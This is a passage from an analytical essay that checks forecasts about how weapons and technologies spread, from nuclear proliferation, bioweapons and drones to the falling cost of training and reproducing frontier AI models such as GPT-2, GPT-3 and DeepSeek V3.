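| India, made in 1963 | 1967 to 1968 | 1974 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
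| India, made in 1966 | 1967 | 1974 | 0.1 |

The agencies had underrated what China could do. They expected its first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, which they had thought China would not have before 1966. They were less wrong about India's abilities than the ratio suggests, because Lavoy writes that Indian scientists could have produced a nuclear explosive a few years before 1974 if their government had ordered a crash programme. The agencies could not know when an Indian prime minister would give approval.

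Yusuf thinks much of the exaggeration came from confusing the means to build a bomb with the motive to build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted building a bomb once it could. Sweden, West Germany and Japan all resisted, although forecasters had at some point treated each as almost certain to go ahead. In 1985 American intelligence concluded that governments in the developing world had weaker incentives to build a bomb than analysts had once thought.

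### Did the warnings stop the spread?

Allison (2009), a political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense, objects to citing Kennedy's warning as an example of alarmism. He argues that the warning, and Kennedy's refusal to accept such a future, spurred governments to prevent it. If so, the forecast proved wrong because governments acted on it. The American government negotiated a ban on atmospheric tests in 1963 and tried to give its allies a share in a joint nuclear force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons, followed in 1968.

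Policy probably kept the number down, but Kennedy's figure would have been too high anyway. McNamara's table listed most countries' motivation as low, very low or unclear before any of these measures had taken effect. The United States had also already promised to defend its allies, and intelligence analysts predicted in 1960 that most European countries would not build their own weapons as long as they trusted those promises.

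Some experts at the time made much better forecasts. Michael Krepon's *Predicting Proliferation* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) singles out George Quester and Lewis Dunn. In 1973 Quester thought that the treaty might persuade most of the world to forgo nuclear weapons, because they were losing their respectability. In 1982 Dunn expected that sensible policies could keep their spread as slow and limited as it had been. Yusuf writes that none of the forecasts he read disputed that nuclear weapons would inevitably spread, which seems unfair to Quester.

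Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that experts overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons partly because of the word "proliferation". The strategist Albert Wohlstetter borrowed it in 1961 from biology, where it means the multiplication of cells. Pelopidas argues that the word encourages experts to think that one country's bomb will lead its neighbours to build their own, and that the number of nuclear states can only rise. By his count, 28 countries gave up their nuclear ambitions and ten succeeded. Egypt abandoned its programme in the 1970s, even though by then it knew more about Israel's bomb and had lost a war to Israel.

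Pelopidas also describes a selection problem like the one in lists of famous bad predictions. Experts remember the countries that surprised them by getting the bomb but forget those that surprised them by stopping. When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, American intelligence remained suspicious long after inspectors had finished. It's hard to say how much of this comes from a metaphor, since people were forecasting an inevitable spread before 1961, and Oppenheimer said much the same in 1945. But the evidence that experts overlooked the countries that stopped doesn't depend on the metaphor.

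### Later nuclear projects took longer

Knowledge does not seem to have been the main barrier to building a bomb, because countries that started late had more difficulty even though they could read what earlier ones had published and buy newer equipment. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, looked at the 17 projects that had a firm commitment from a country's leaders to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, and those three took about 17 years.

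Lack of money doesn't explain why some countries failed. They had a higher average income per person at the start of their projects ($5,520) than the countries that succeeded ($3,773). Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. The treaty is a more plausible explanation, but Hymans points out that inspections were weak until the early 1990s, well after the slowdown had begun.

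Hymans attributes this to management. Scientists in the early projects could make technical decisions without much interference, even in the Soviet Union, whereas many later projects belonged to rulers who overrode their experts and promoted flatterers. China succeeded in nine years, although it was poor and in turmoil. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected his scientists from politics.

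Seventeen cases is a small sample, and the countries with the best institutions had mostly either built a bomb by 1970 or decided not to, so the later group was bound to include more badly run projects. The finding still weakens forecasts that nuclear weapons will spread because information and equipment are available. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, said that with a hundred million dollars "you can be your own nuclear power", but Iraq had spent about ten times that amount without building a bomb.

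### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, tried to find out how much of the barrier to building a nuclear weapon was knowledge. It asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to design a bomb using only published sources, and a third joined them a year later. The laboratory allowed its own experts to communicate with the three only in writing, so that their reactions would not give away information. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because nobody knew which country would be next to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has released the surviving records.

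The team finished its design after about three person-years of work. In 1967 the laboratory staged a hypothetical test, and a State Department official wrote that the team had achieved a workable design. Years later a team member recalled James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, saying that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

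Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, is sceptical in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* and suspects that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most. The government has blacked out nearly everything in the report that would show whether the bomb would have worked, but the remaining text includes a review by two Livermore scientists who thought that the designers' confidence in the size of the explosion was unjustified. In documents released in 2025, Frank tells officials that the experiment was a success. This is better evidence than a recollection, but the technical grounds are still secret.

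Even a perfect design would have left most of the work undone. The report estimated that an imaginary country would need to spend about $60 million on plants to produce plutonium, and about $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff. Three people using library materials could produce the design, or something close to it, but they could not do the rest. They were not typical physicists either, since Frank put them in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

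In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), Graham Allison judged that a terrorist nuclear attack was more likely than not by 2014 if governments kept doing what they were doing, a forecast he later restated for the Belfer Center at Harvard. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar asked experts for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and HSToday reports that the average answer was 29.2 percent. Almost 80 percent of them thought terrorists were more likely than a state to carry out such an attack.

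No such attack has happened, and no private group has built a bomb. This is consistent with the average view in Lugar's survey that there would probably be no attack. Allison's forecast did worse, although it was conditional, and governments have since done more to secure nuclear material. Both forecasts assumed that terrorists would steal or buy what they needed, because hardly anyone expected them to make their own plutonium. The most modest forecast, that private groups could not produce nuclear material themselves, has held up best.

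### Biological weapons and practical skill

Growing a microbe does not require a plant the size of Hanford, and the tools for reading and making DNA have quickly become cheap. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that reading a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and less than $600 in 2021. The price halved about every 14 months, falling faster than the price of searching for DES keys. The price of making DNA to order fell from several dollars a letter around 2000 to less than ten cents.

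Many experts expected dangerous uses to follow. In 2002 the British astronomer Martin Rees predicted on the website Long Bets that biological terrorism or error would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020. In 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress predicted in *World at Risk* that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and said they were more likely to use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. No biological attack on that scale took place.

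The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted Rees's bet in 2017. COVID-19 then caused far more than a million casualties, so who won depends on whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, which scientists and intelligence agencies have disagreed about. Either result would be weak evidence about small actors, because the bet covered both terrorism and error, and the suspected laboratory was a large state institute.

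Social scientists have an explanation for why cheaper DNA has not made biological weapons correspondingly easy to make. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that building a bomb takes skills that nobody can fully write down, and that engineers learn them by working alongside people who already have them. James Frank made a similar point about the Nth Country Experiment when he said that transferring understanding to another country is much harder than handing over a few pieces of paper. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applied the idea to biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argued that living material behaves unpredictably, that a process that works in one laboratory often fails in another, and that a programme needs stable teams whose members share what they learn. Even the Soviet Union's enormous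 programme had to move experienced staff from one site to another to get production working.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the most important test of the argument because it had money, privacy, trained scientists and a wish to kill large numbers of people. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), describe several years of failed attempts to make biological weapons. In 1993 the cult sprayed what it thought was a deadly agent from a Tokyo rooftop, but the strain was harmless and nobody is known to have caught the disease. It had more success with chemical weapons. In 1995 it killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin, far fewer than it had hoped.

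The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who had worked on anthrax at an army laboratory for many years. If the FBI was right, one person could carry out such an attack, but that person had learned how at a large institution.

There is little evidence, because very few groups have tried. As with Japan and Sweden, a forecaster who sees nothing happen cannot easily tell whether people were unable or unwilling. The skill barrier could also shrink unnoticed if companies sell as a service what used to take years to learn, or if software can help a beginner through difficulties that written instructions leave out.

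Researchers have begun to test the second possibility with AI. *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Jasper Götting, Pedro Medeiros and colleagues, poses questions about practical laboratory problems that virologists learn to solve by experience. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 44 percent. In the same year the developer Anthropic reported that people who used its Claude Opus 4 model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Both results are evidence that AI can put some supposedly unwritten knowledge into words.

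Doing the work is harder. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had 153 novices attempt a series of harmless virology tasks in a laboratory. Half could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

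When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but their data were consistent with anything from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists in a few weeks. It is weaker evidence about today's models, which are much more capable. It also didn't test people who already had some training, who may well lack advice rather than practice.

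### Drones

Forecasters of drone warfare disagreed about whether small actors could handle the technology. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argued more generally that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force has to reorganise. Money matters less if the equipment has civilian uses, because commercial buyers then pay for much of its development. He argued that cheap innovations requiring a lot of reorganisation, such as suicide bombing, can favour new groups over old armies, which have more habits to break.

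Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that drones would spread much more slowly than most commentators expected. Building a military drone requires advanced engineering and an industry that can combine sensors, engines, software and weapons. Its users also need bases, communications links, trained crews and analysts to interpret the data it collects. Even rich countries with strong aircraft industries had struggled to produce good drones, so they expected poor states and armed groups to struggle more.

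These forecasts were mostly right about large, advanced drones. An American Reaper costs around $30 million, and only a few countries can build anything like it. But countries that could not build armed drones could buy them. Turkey has sold its much cheaper Bayraktar TB2 to about thirty countries, including poor ones such as Ethiopia, Mali and Burkina Faso. No armed group has built an equivalent of the Reaper, and the groups with the longest-range drones, such as the Houthis in Yemen, got much of their technology from Iran.

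Cheap drones spread almost immediately. In October 2016 a small drone belonging to Islamic State, the jihadist group then holding the Iraqi city of Mosul, killed two Kurdish fighters with a hidden explosive. Over the following months the group fitted shop-bought quadcopters to drop small munitions on Iraqi troops. General Raymond Thomas, who led American special operations forces, said that the Iraqi advance nearly stopped on a day when 70 drones were in the air. Islamic State had no aircraft industry, but consumer electronics companies had already paid to develop the cameras, batteries, motors and flight controls, much as buyers of microprocessors paid for the chips that ended Grosch's law.

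After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukrainian volunteers and small workshops began to assemble the same kind of drone in very large numbers, using racing-style models that carried explosives and cost about $500 each. By 2024 Ukraine was making around two million drones a year, and Russia was making them on a similar scale. They became one of the main ways both armies destroyed vehicles and killed soldiers. The TB2 did well in the first weeks but became much less useful once Russia had properly organised its air defences.

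Gilli and Gilli's forecast was wrong about the ability to hit a vehicle a few kilometres away, but it has held up fairly well for the ability to fly a large armed aircraft for hours over distant territory. In 2016 most people who talked about drone warfare meant the large aircraft, but a reader worried about terrorism would have cared more about the short-range attacks.

Horowitz's theory fits Ukraine better, since the drones were cheap but using them took a great deal of organisation. The armed forces had to train thousands of pilots, supply them with parts and change their radio equipment every few weeks to get past Russian jamming, and in 2024 they made drone forces a separate branch. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and attacked air bases thousands of kilometres from the front. An armed group could probably have afforded the drones,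 but the operation took about 18 months to prepare.

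## The cost of training a frontier model and of matching it later

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing, as breaking DES did, and engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together for months. Most forecasts about who could build such models have focused on the computing, because it costs the most and outsiders can estimate its price. The largest training run tends to cost more each year, and a forecaster who looks only at that trend will expect advanced AI to stay with a few companies. But training a new model to any fixed earlier level costs less each year, which on its own would lead a forecaster to expect that almost anyone will soon be able to build advanced AI.

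### The rising price of the largest run

Researchers usually define a model's cost as the cost of its final training run, the long computation that produces the released model's parameters. They add up the electricity and the share of the chips' purchase price that the run uses up. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 3.5 times a year for the period since 2020. The amount of computation in frontier runs grew fivefold a year over that period, while performance per dollar of AI chips has lately grown about 1.5 times a year. Five divided by 1.5 is 3.3, so these two trends account for nearly all of the rise in cost.

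Epoch estimates that the final training run cost about $50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), $2.1 million for GPT-3 (2020) and $41 million for GPT-4 (2023), according to the governance proposal *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Other estimates for the same models are several times higher, because some analysts count failed runs, staff or the market price of renting chips. The growth in cost seems to have slowed since GPT-4. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch's data, found that by July 2026 the most expensive known run had cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4's, which means the cost doubled about once a year.

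Part of the slowdown may be an illusion, since companies have stopped publishing the details that Epoch needs. But the large developers have also shifted much of their computing to experiments, to find the best recipe before they commit to a long run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on final runs. Total spending does not appear to be slowing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, though that includes running its models for customers.

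The accuracy of some cost forecasts depends on whether they refer to one training run or a whole research programme. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in April 2024 that training a frontier model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. If he meant the final run, he was probably too high by a factor of about ten, since *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost for the 2026 generation in the hundreds of millions of dollars, based partly on a consultancy's estimates. If he meant all the computing that a company uses to develop its models, OpenAI's spending had already reached $5 billion in 2024.

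### The falling price of a fixed level

The cost of matching an earlier model falls partly because chips improve. Epoch's figure of about 1.5 times more performance per dollar each year means that the price of a given amount of computation halves every 1.7 years, the same rate that Wiener's designs implied for DES machines. Better hardware was the only reason the cost of a DES search fell, because the task always took the same number of key trials. AI developers can also reach the same result with fewer operations.

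Some of these savings come from algorithms. In 2022, researchers at Google's DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text. Correcting this cut the computation needed to reach GPT-3's level by about two-thirds. Others come from better data. Developers now filter web text heavily, write synthetic examples aimed at the skills they want, and use distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher model's capabilities while using about 3 percent of the computation.

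Estimates of how fast the cost of matching a model falls vary a great deal. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three in which the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. With cheaper chips included, the price would fall four- to sixfold a year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025) finds a much faster fall in computation. For each of several scores on an index of benchmarks, it tracks the least computation any model had used to reach that score from 2023 to 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

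That result is shaky, because the rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. One critic thought the average depended on two models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers had probably used far more computation than they needed. When the author left them out, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. A harder objection to answer is that later developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, so a model could match an old score without having the abilities of the model that first reached it. The author's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with a range from two to 200. Epoch AI's essay estimates tenfold, with a range from two to 50, and describes the data as poor.

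As with DES, how fast the price falls matters more than the starting price. Suppose a run costs $41 million and a group has $100,000. The group could afford the run after about six and a half years if the price falls 2.5-fold a year, or after just over two and a half if it falls tenfold.

### How the leader can stay ahead while everyone gains

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of how an AI developer's investment determines performance. Hardware turns an investment of *i* dollars into *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Performance is therefore *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), and the same investment yields higher performance each year as chips and algorithms improve.

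The improvement has two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes less money than before. The performance effect is that a given sum of money buys more performance. People who expect AI to spread usually think of the access effect and forget that the richest developers benefit from the performance effect at the same time.

They illustrate this with a large investor at the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. Suppose the investor has $100 million to spend, the company $5 million, and the individual or group $50,000. "Capability X" initially costs $200 million to reach, and that cost falls fourfold each year.

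| Year | Cost of reaching Capability X | Who can newly afford it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | nobody |
| 1 | $50 million | the large investor |
| 3 | $3.1 million | the mid-sized company |
| 6 | $49,000 | the individual |

By year 6 the individual has Capability X, but the large investor's $100 million now buys what would have cost $410 billion at the start. The large investor has reached every new capability first. With fixed budgets, the gap in time between any two actors stays constant. If one has *r* times as much money as the other and costs fall by a factor *g* each year, the poorer one reaches each capability log *r* / log *g* years later. The individual is therefore five and a half years behind the large investor.

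Frontier budgets have grown, however. If the large investor's spending grows 3.5-fold a year, the individual's stays the same, and costs fall fourfold a year, the individual takes about 1.9 years to match each year of frontier progress. If costs fall 15-fold a year, it takes about a year and a half. In both cases the individual can eventually match every generation, but waits longer for each one than for the one before.

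Pilz and colleagues describe several circumstances that would break the pattern. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains little by spending more, and everyone else catches up. Some dangerous capabilities may never have needed a large budget. An early version of DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computation to train that GPT-3 did, and a small group could perhaps build a biological tool of that kind from the start. The biggest developers also keep their best methods secret, and some design their own chips, so efficiency may not improve equally for everyone. The analysis covers only people who train their own models, not those who rent or download someone else's.

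### GPT-2, from $43,000 to $73

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, on 14 February 2019. It held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the smallest version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. OpenAI said at the outset that some researchers could reproduce its work, but that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give people time to discuss the risks.

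This was a reasonable forecast, though OpenAI gave no timeframe to check it against. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2. They used roughly $50,000 worth of computing, which Google gave them free under a program for researchers. The full GPT-2 was therefore exclusive to OpenAI for about six months, and its exclusivity ended before the cost of matching it had fallen at all. Gokaslan later said that a high-school student could have done it with enough money and the training code that the chip company Nvidia had published.

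Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that the original GPT-2 training run used 32 of Google's AI chips for a week at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000 (quoted in Willison, 2026). In July 2024 he reproduced the model in 24 hours on one rented machine with eight Nvidia chips, for $672, according to Best of AI's summary of *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). In January 2026 he spent about $73 to train a model that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests, using the same type of machine for just over three hours.

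Over the seven years the price fell about 2.5-fold a year, halving every nine months. It fell a little over twofold a year from 2019 to 2024 and about fourfold a year from 2024 to 2026. The comparison between 2024 and 2026 isn't exact, because Karpathy had not finished tuning the 2024 program and did not test it thoroughly. But he used the same kind of chip both times and paid nearly the same hourly rent, so the ninefold fall between the two runs came almost entirely from better software and data. In March 2026 a change of training data alone cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. A run of that length costs about $48 at the January rate.

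These prices cover one run by someone who already knows the training method. Karpathy and the volunteers whose improvements he used spent a great deal of time developing it, and they shared the results for free.

### Who reproduced GPT-3

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and took much longer to reproduce. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, tracked who built similar models. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months. After about a year, the South Korean internet company Naver and AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up that had raised about $34.5 million, had large models of the same general kind. Meta was the first organisation to copy GPT-3 deliberately and publish the result, releasing OPT-175B in May 2022, two years after GPT-3.

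Cottier was 85 percent confident that every publicly known model of this class had come from a machine learning company with more than $10 million, working alone or with a university or state body. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, tried to replicate GPT-3 with free computing from a cloud company, but its model was weaker and about a ninth of the size. BLOOM, an open model that an international project produced in 2022, depended on the company Hugging Face and on French state agencies that provided about $3.4 million of computing.

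He estimated that OpenAI's final run had cost $12 million and Meta's $1.7 million. With trial runs and preliminary experiments, the totals were about $49 million and $6 million. OpenAI's core team had 25 people and Meta's had 11. Most of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, and from public software for training across many chips at once.

Skill and money could partly substitute for each other. A team with about $2 million for all its computing could hardly afford a mistake, so it would have needed expertise and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, four people with two years' combined experience could have failed a few times and still succeeded. Cottier thought computing was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. The skill barrier was lower than for biological weapons, where some groups failed despite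 having plenty of money and several years.

The table puts the GPT series beside an older one from Pilz and colleagues, for software that classifies photographs.

| Fixed level | Earlier price | Later price | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs | over $1,000 (2017) | $5 (2021) | about 3.8-fold |
| GPT-2 | $43,000 (2019) | $73 (2026) | about 2.5-fold |
| GPT-3, final run | $12 million (2020) | $1.7 million (2022) | about 2.7-fold |

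These rates are well below the tenfold or more that the benchmark studies found. One reason is that Karpathy and Meta trained from scratch on ordinary text, while many of the models in the benchmark studies learned partly from the outputs of stronger ones. Another may be the size of the training runs, because better methods can save more computation in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared an older type of neural network with the transformer, the type behind current language models. The transformer cut the computation needed for the same result about 6-fold in a tiny run and 26-fold in a run 30 times as large. Extrapolated to the size of real frontier models, the saving would exceed 20,000-fold, but this extends the trend five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

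If this is right, large developers gain much more from a new algorithm than small ones do, contrary to the assumption that a discovery helps everyone equally. A forecaster estimating when a small group could train a model from scratch should therefore use a rate of about 2.5 to 4 a year. The higher rates apply to developers who can learn from a stronger model.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

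In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model about as good as OpenAI's leading general-purpose model of the time, and gave its training cost as $5.576 million. Many people concluded that frontier AI had become cheap. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* calls the figure a "structural refutation" of the story that only enormous spending could produce such a model. (It attaches the number to R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on top of V3 and released a month later.)

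DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million cost of its final training run by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about two months. According to the company's report, the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying a cluster, which DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had paid for over several years. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent well over $1 billion on servers.

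The like-for-like comparison is with GPT-4's final training run, which Epoch estimates cost $41 million. The cost fell to $5.6 million in 21 months, or about threefold a year, for a somewhat better model. That is impressive engineering, but roughly in line with the trend.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what its experiments cost. The closest evidence comes from two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up about 23 percent of MiniMax's spending on computing for research and 12 percent of Z.ai's, compared with 10 percent at OpenAI. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, the research behind V3 used between $25 million and $58 million of computing. A company that follows others should need fewer experiments because it can see what worked. MiniMax's figure fits this but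 Z.ai's doesn't, so the evidence from these three companies is inconclusive.

Over twelve months in 2024 and 2025, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and Z.ai spent $216 million, while OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024. A start-up could therefore follow the frontier on about a thirtieth of the leader's budget, and several did. That lowers the barrier for companies that can raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Criminal groups and university teams can't raise anywhere near that much, so when one of them has a model of V3's quality, it has downloaded it.

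### What the leading companies said in 2023

At an event in New Delhi in June 2023, the investor Rajan Anandan asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether three very good engineers with $10 million could build a serious model of their own. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" and that it was a founder's job to try anyway. After DeepSeek released V3, many people quoted the remark as a blunder.

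DeepSeek did not refute Altman's forecast, at least for the kind of team Anandan asked about. It had well over a hundred staff and a rich parent company, and its final training run alone cost more than half of Anandan's $10 million. In the three and a half years since the forecast, no team of three with that budget has competed with OpenAI's best models. The forecast has held so far, but it has no duration ratio because Altman set no end date.

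Altman's forecast would look worse if it had been about matching a fixed level of capability. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026. A small, skilled team with $10 million could perhaps now match the OpenAI of June 2023, but OpenAI has since advanced. Altman was talking about competing, which means keeping up with such advances, and large institutions tend to keep capabilities of that sort.

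Anthropic made a stronger claim two months before Altman's. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on an investor document in which the company planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as any then in existence. In it, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This forecast covers all rivals, including states and the largest technology companies, and has no end date. It can't be proved wrong before 2027, because the cycles it refers to come after the 2026 models.

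The early evidence on Anthropic's prediction is mixed. Elon Musk's xAI, which did not exist when Anthropic wrote the document, trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run. So a newcomer with enough money could still join the leaders in time to be one of the companies Anthropic had in mind. But Grok 4 did not give xAI a marked lead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. Transformer reports a suspicion that xAI lacked some of its rivals' algorithmic improvements. If so, the leaders have some of the advantage Anthropic predicted, because they have accumulated know-how that money alone doesn't buy.

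### Rules written for a few developers

Governments and researchers were designing rules at the same time, and many of their proposals assumed there would be few developers to regulate. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. President Biden's executive order that October required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* takes its institutions from nuclear policy, including an inspection agency and a non-proliferation treaty. It estimates that each generation of models costs about ten times as much as the last.

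Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, objected to licensing AI models in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability was falling quickly, so the high cost that made licensing look enforceable would not last, and more and more people would be able to train such models without a license. They also argued that licensing would protect established companies from competition, and that if everyone depended on a few models, a flaw in one would affect everyone.

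Experts were right that a training-computation threshold stops identifying dangerous models as methods improve. If Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and GPT-5 took a fifth as many, GPT-5 would have been close to the 10²⁶ threshold, even though it was one of the best models in the world. The US government had already faced this problem with its speed limits on exported computers. But unlike those limits, a training-computation threshold can still identify the companies most likely to reach a new danger first.

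Pilz and colleagues defend regulation by arguing that if the most severe risks appear first in the largest models, overseeing a few big developers catches them early, "at least for a time". Governments can use that time to prepare defences before the access effect brings the same capability to others. The dispute is largely about how long this period would last, and about dangers such as biological ones, where having a better model may not help the defender. Regulators have at least been right that frontier models are expensive to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the development of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and says that independent researchers cannot afford to replicate one.

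### The meek models argument

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that the frontier's lead will eventually shrink. They compare two developers who train on the same kind of data and start with budgets of $1,000. One multiplies its budget by 3.6 each year, while the other, the "meek" one, keeps spending $1,000. According to a 2026 brief on the paper from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the gap between their models widens at first, peaks and then closes.

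This happens because of diminishing returns. Developers measure a language model by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Loss falls towards a floor as computation grows, and each tenfold increase in computation reduces it by less than the last. The MIT researchers assume that algorithms double the effective computation every eight months and that chips follow Moore's law. The effective computation that the meek developer's $1,000 buys therefore grows about fourfold each year, while the leader's grows about 14-fold.

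In a simplified calculation based on the usual scaling laws, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks roughly as computation to the power −0.15. After *t* years, the gap between the two models, as a fraction of that part's starting value, is about 4^(−0.15*t*) − 14.4^(−0.15*t*). The gap is zero at the start, peaks at about 0.24 after three and a half years, and falls to 0.11 after ten years and 0.02 after twenty. By year twenty, the leader is spending more than a hundred billion times as much money as the meek developer, which no real company could do, for only a slightly lower loss.

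Whether this matters depends on what a small difference in loss means. After ten years in the same calculation, the meek model still has 12.5 percent of its original avoidable error and the leader has 1.8 percent. The difference has shrunk, but the leader's avoidable error, which equaled its rival's at the start, is now a seventh of it. A casual user might not notice, but someone who needs a model to get hundreds of steps right in a row would notice clearly. Pilz and colleagues similarly distinguish performance, which improves smoothly, from capabilities, which can appear suddenly.

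The argument also assumes that the meek developer gets the full benefit of every algorithmic improvement, which the evidence on the size of training runs makes doubtful. Jay Stanley (2025), in *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*, reached a similarly hopeful conclusion for the American Civil Liberties Union because he thought the benefits of making models bigger had levelled off. But progress at the frontier did not level off, and by Epoch AI's index the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning.

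Developers train reasoning models partly by letting them practise on problems with checkable answers, so the models do more than imitate text. The MIT researchers say they are unsure whether their result holds for models that learn from synthetic data or acquire skills that people lack. They also make an exception for contests such as competitive games, where a slight edge can decide the outcome and a developer whose spending grows exponentially might keep extending its lead, at least until both sides play almost perfectly.

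## The cost of using a capability once it exists

Most people who use an AI model could not afford to train one. They pay only to use it, and that cost depends on how much text the model processes and how often it gets the task right.

### Cost per successful task

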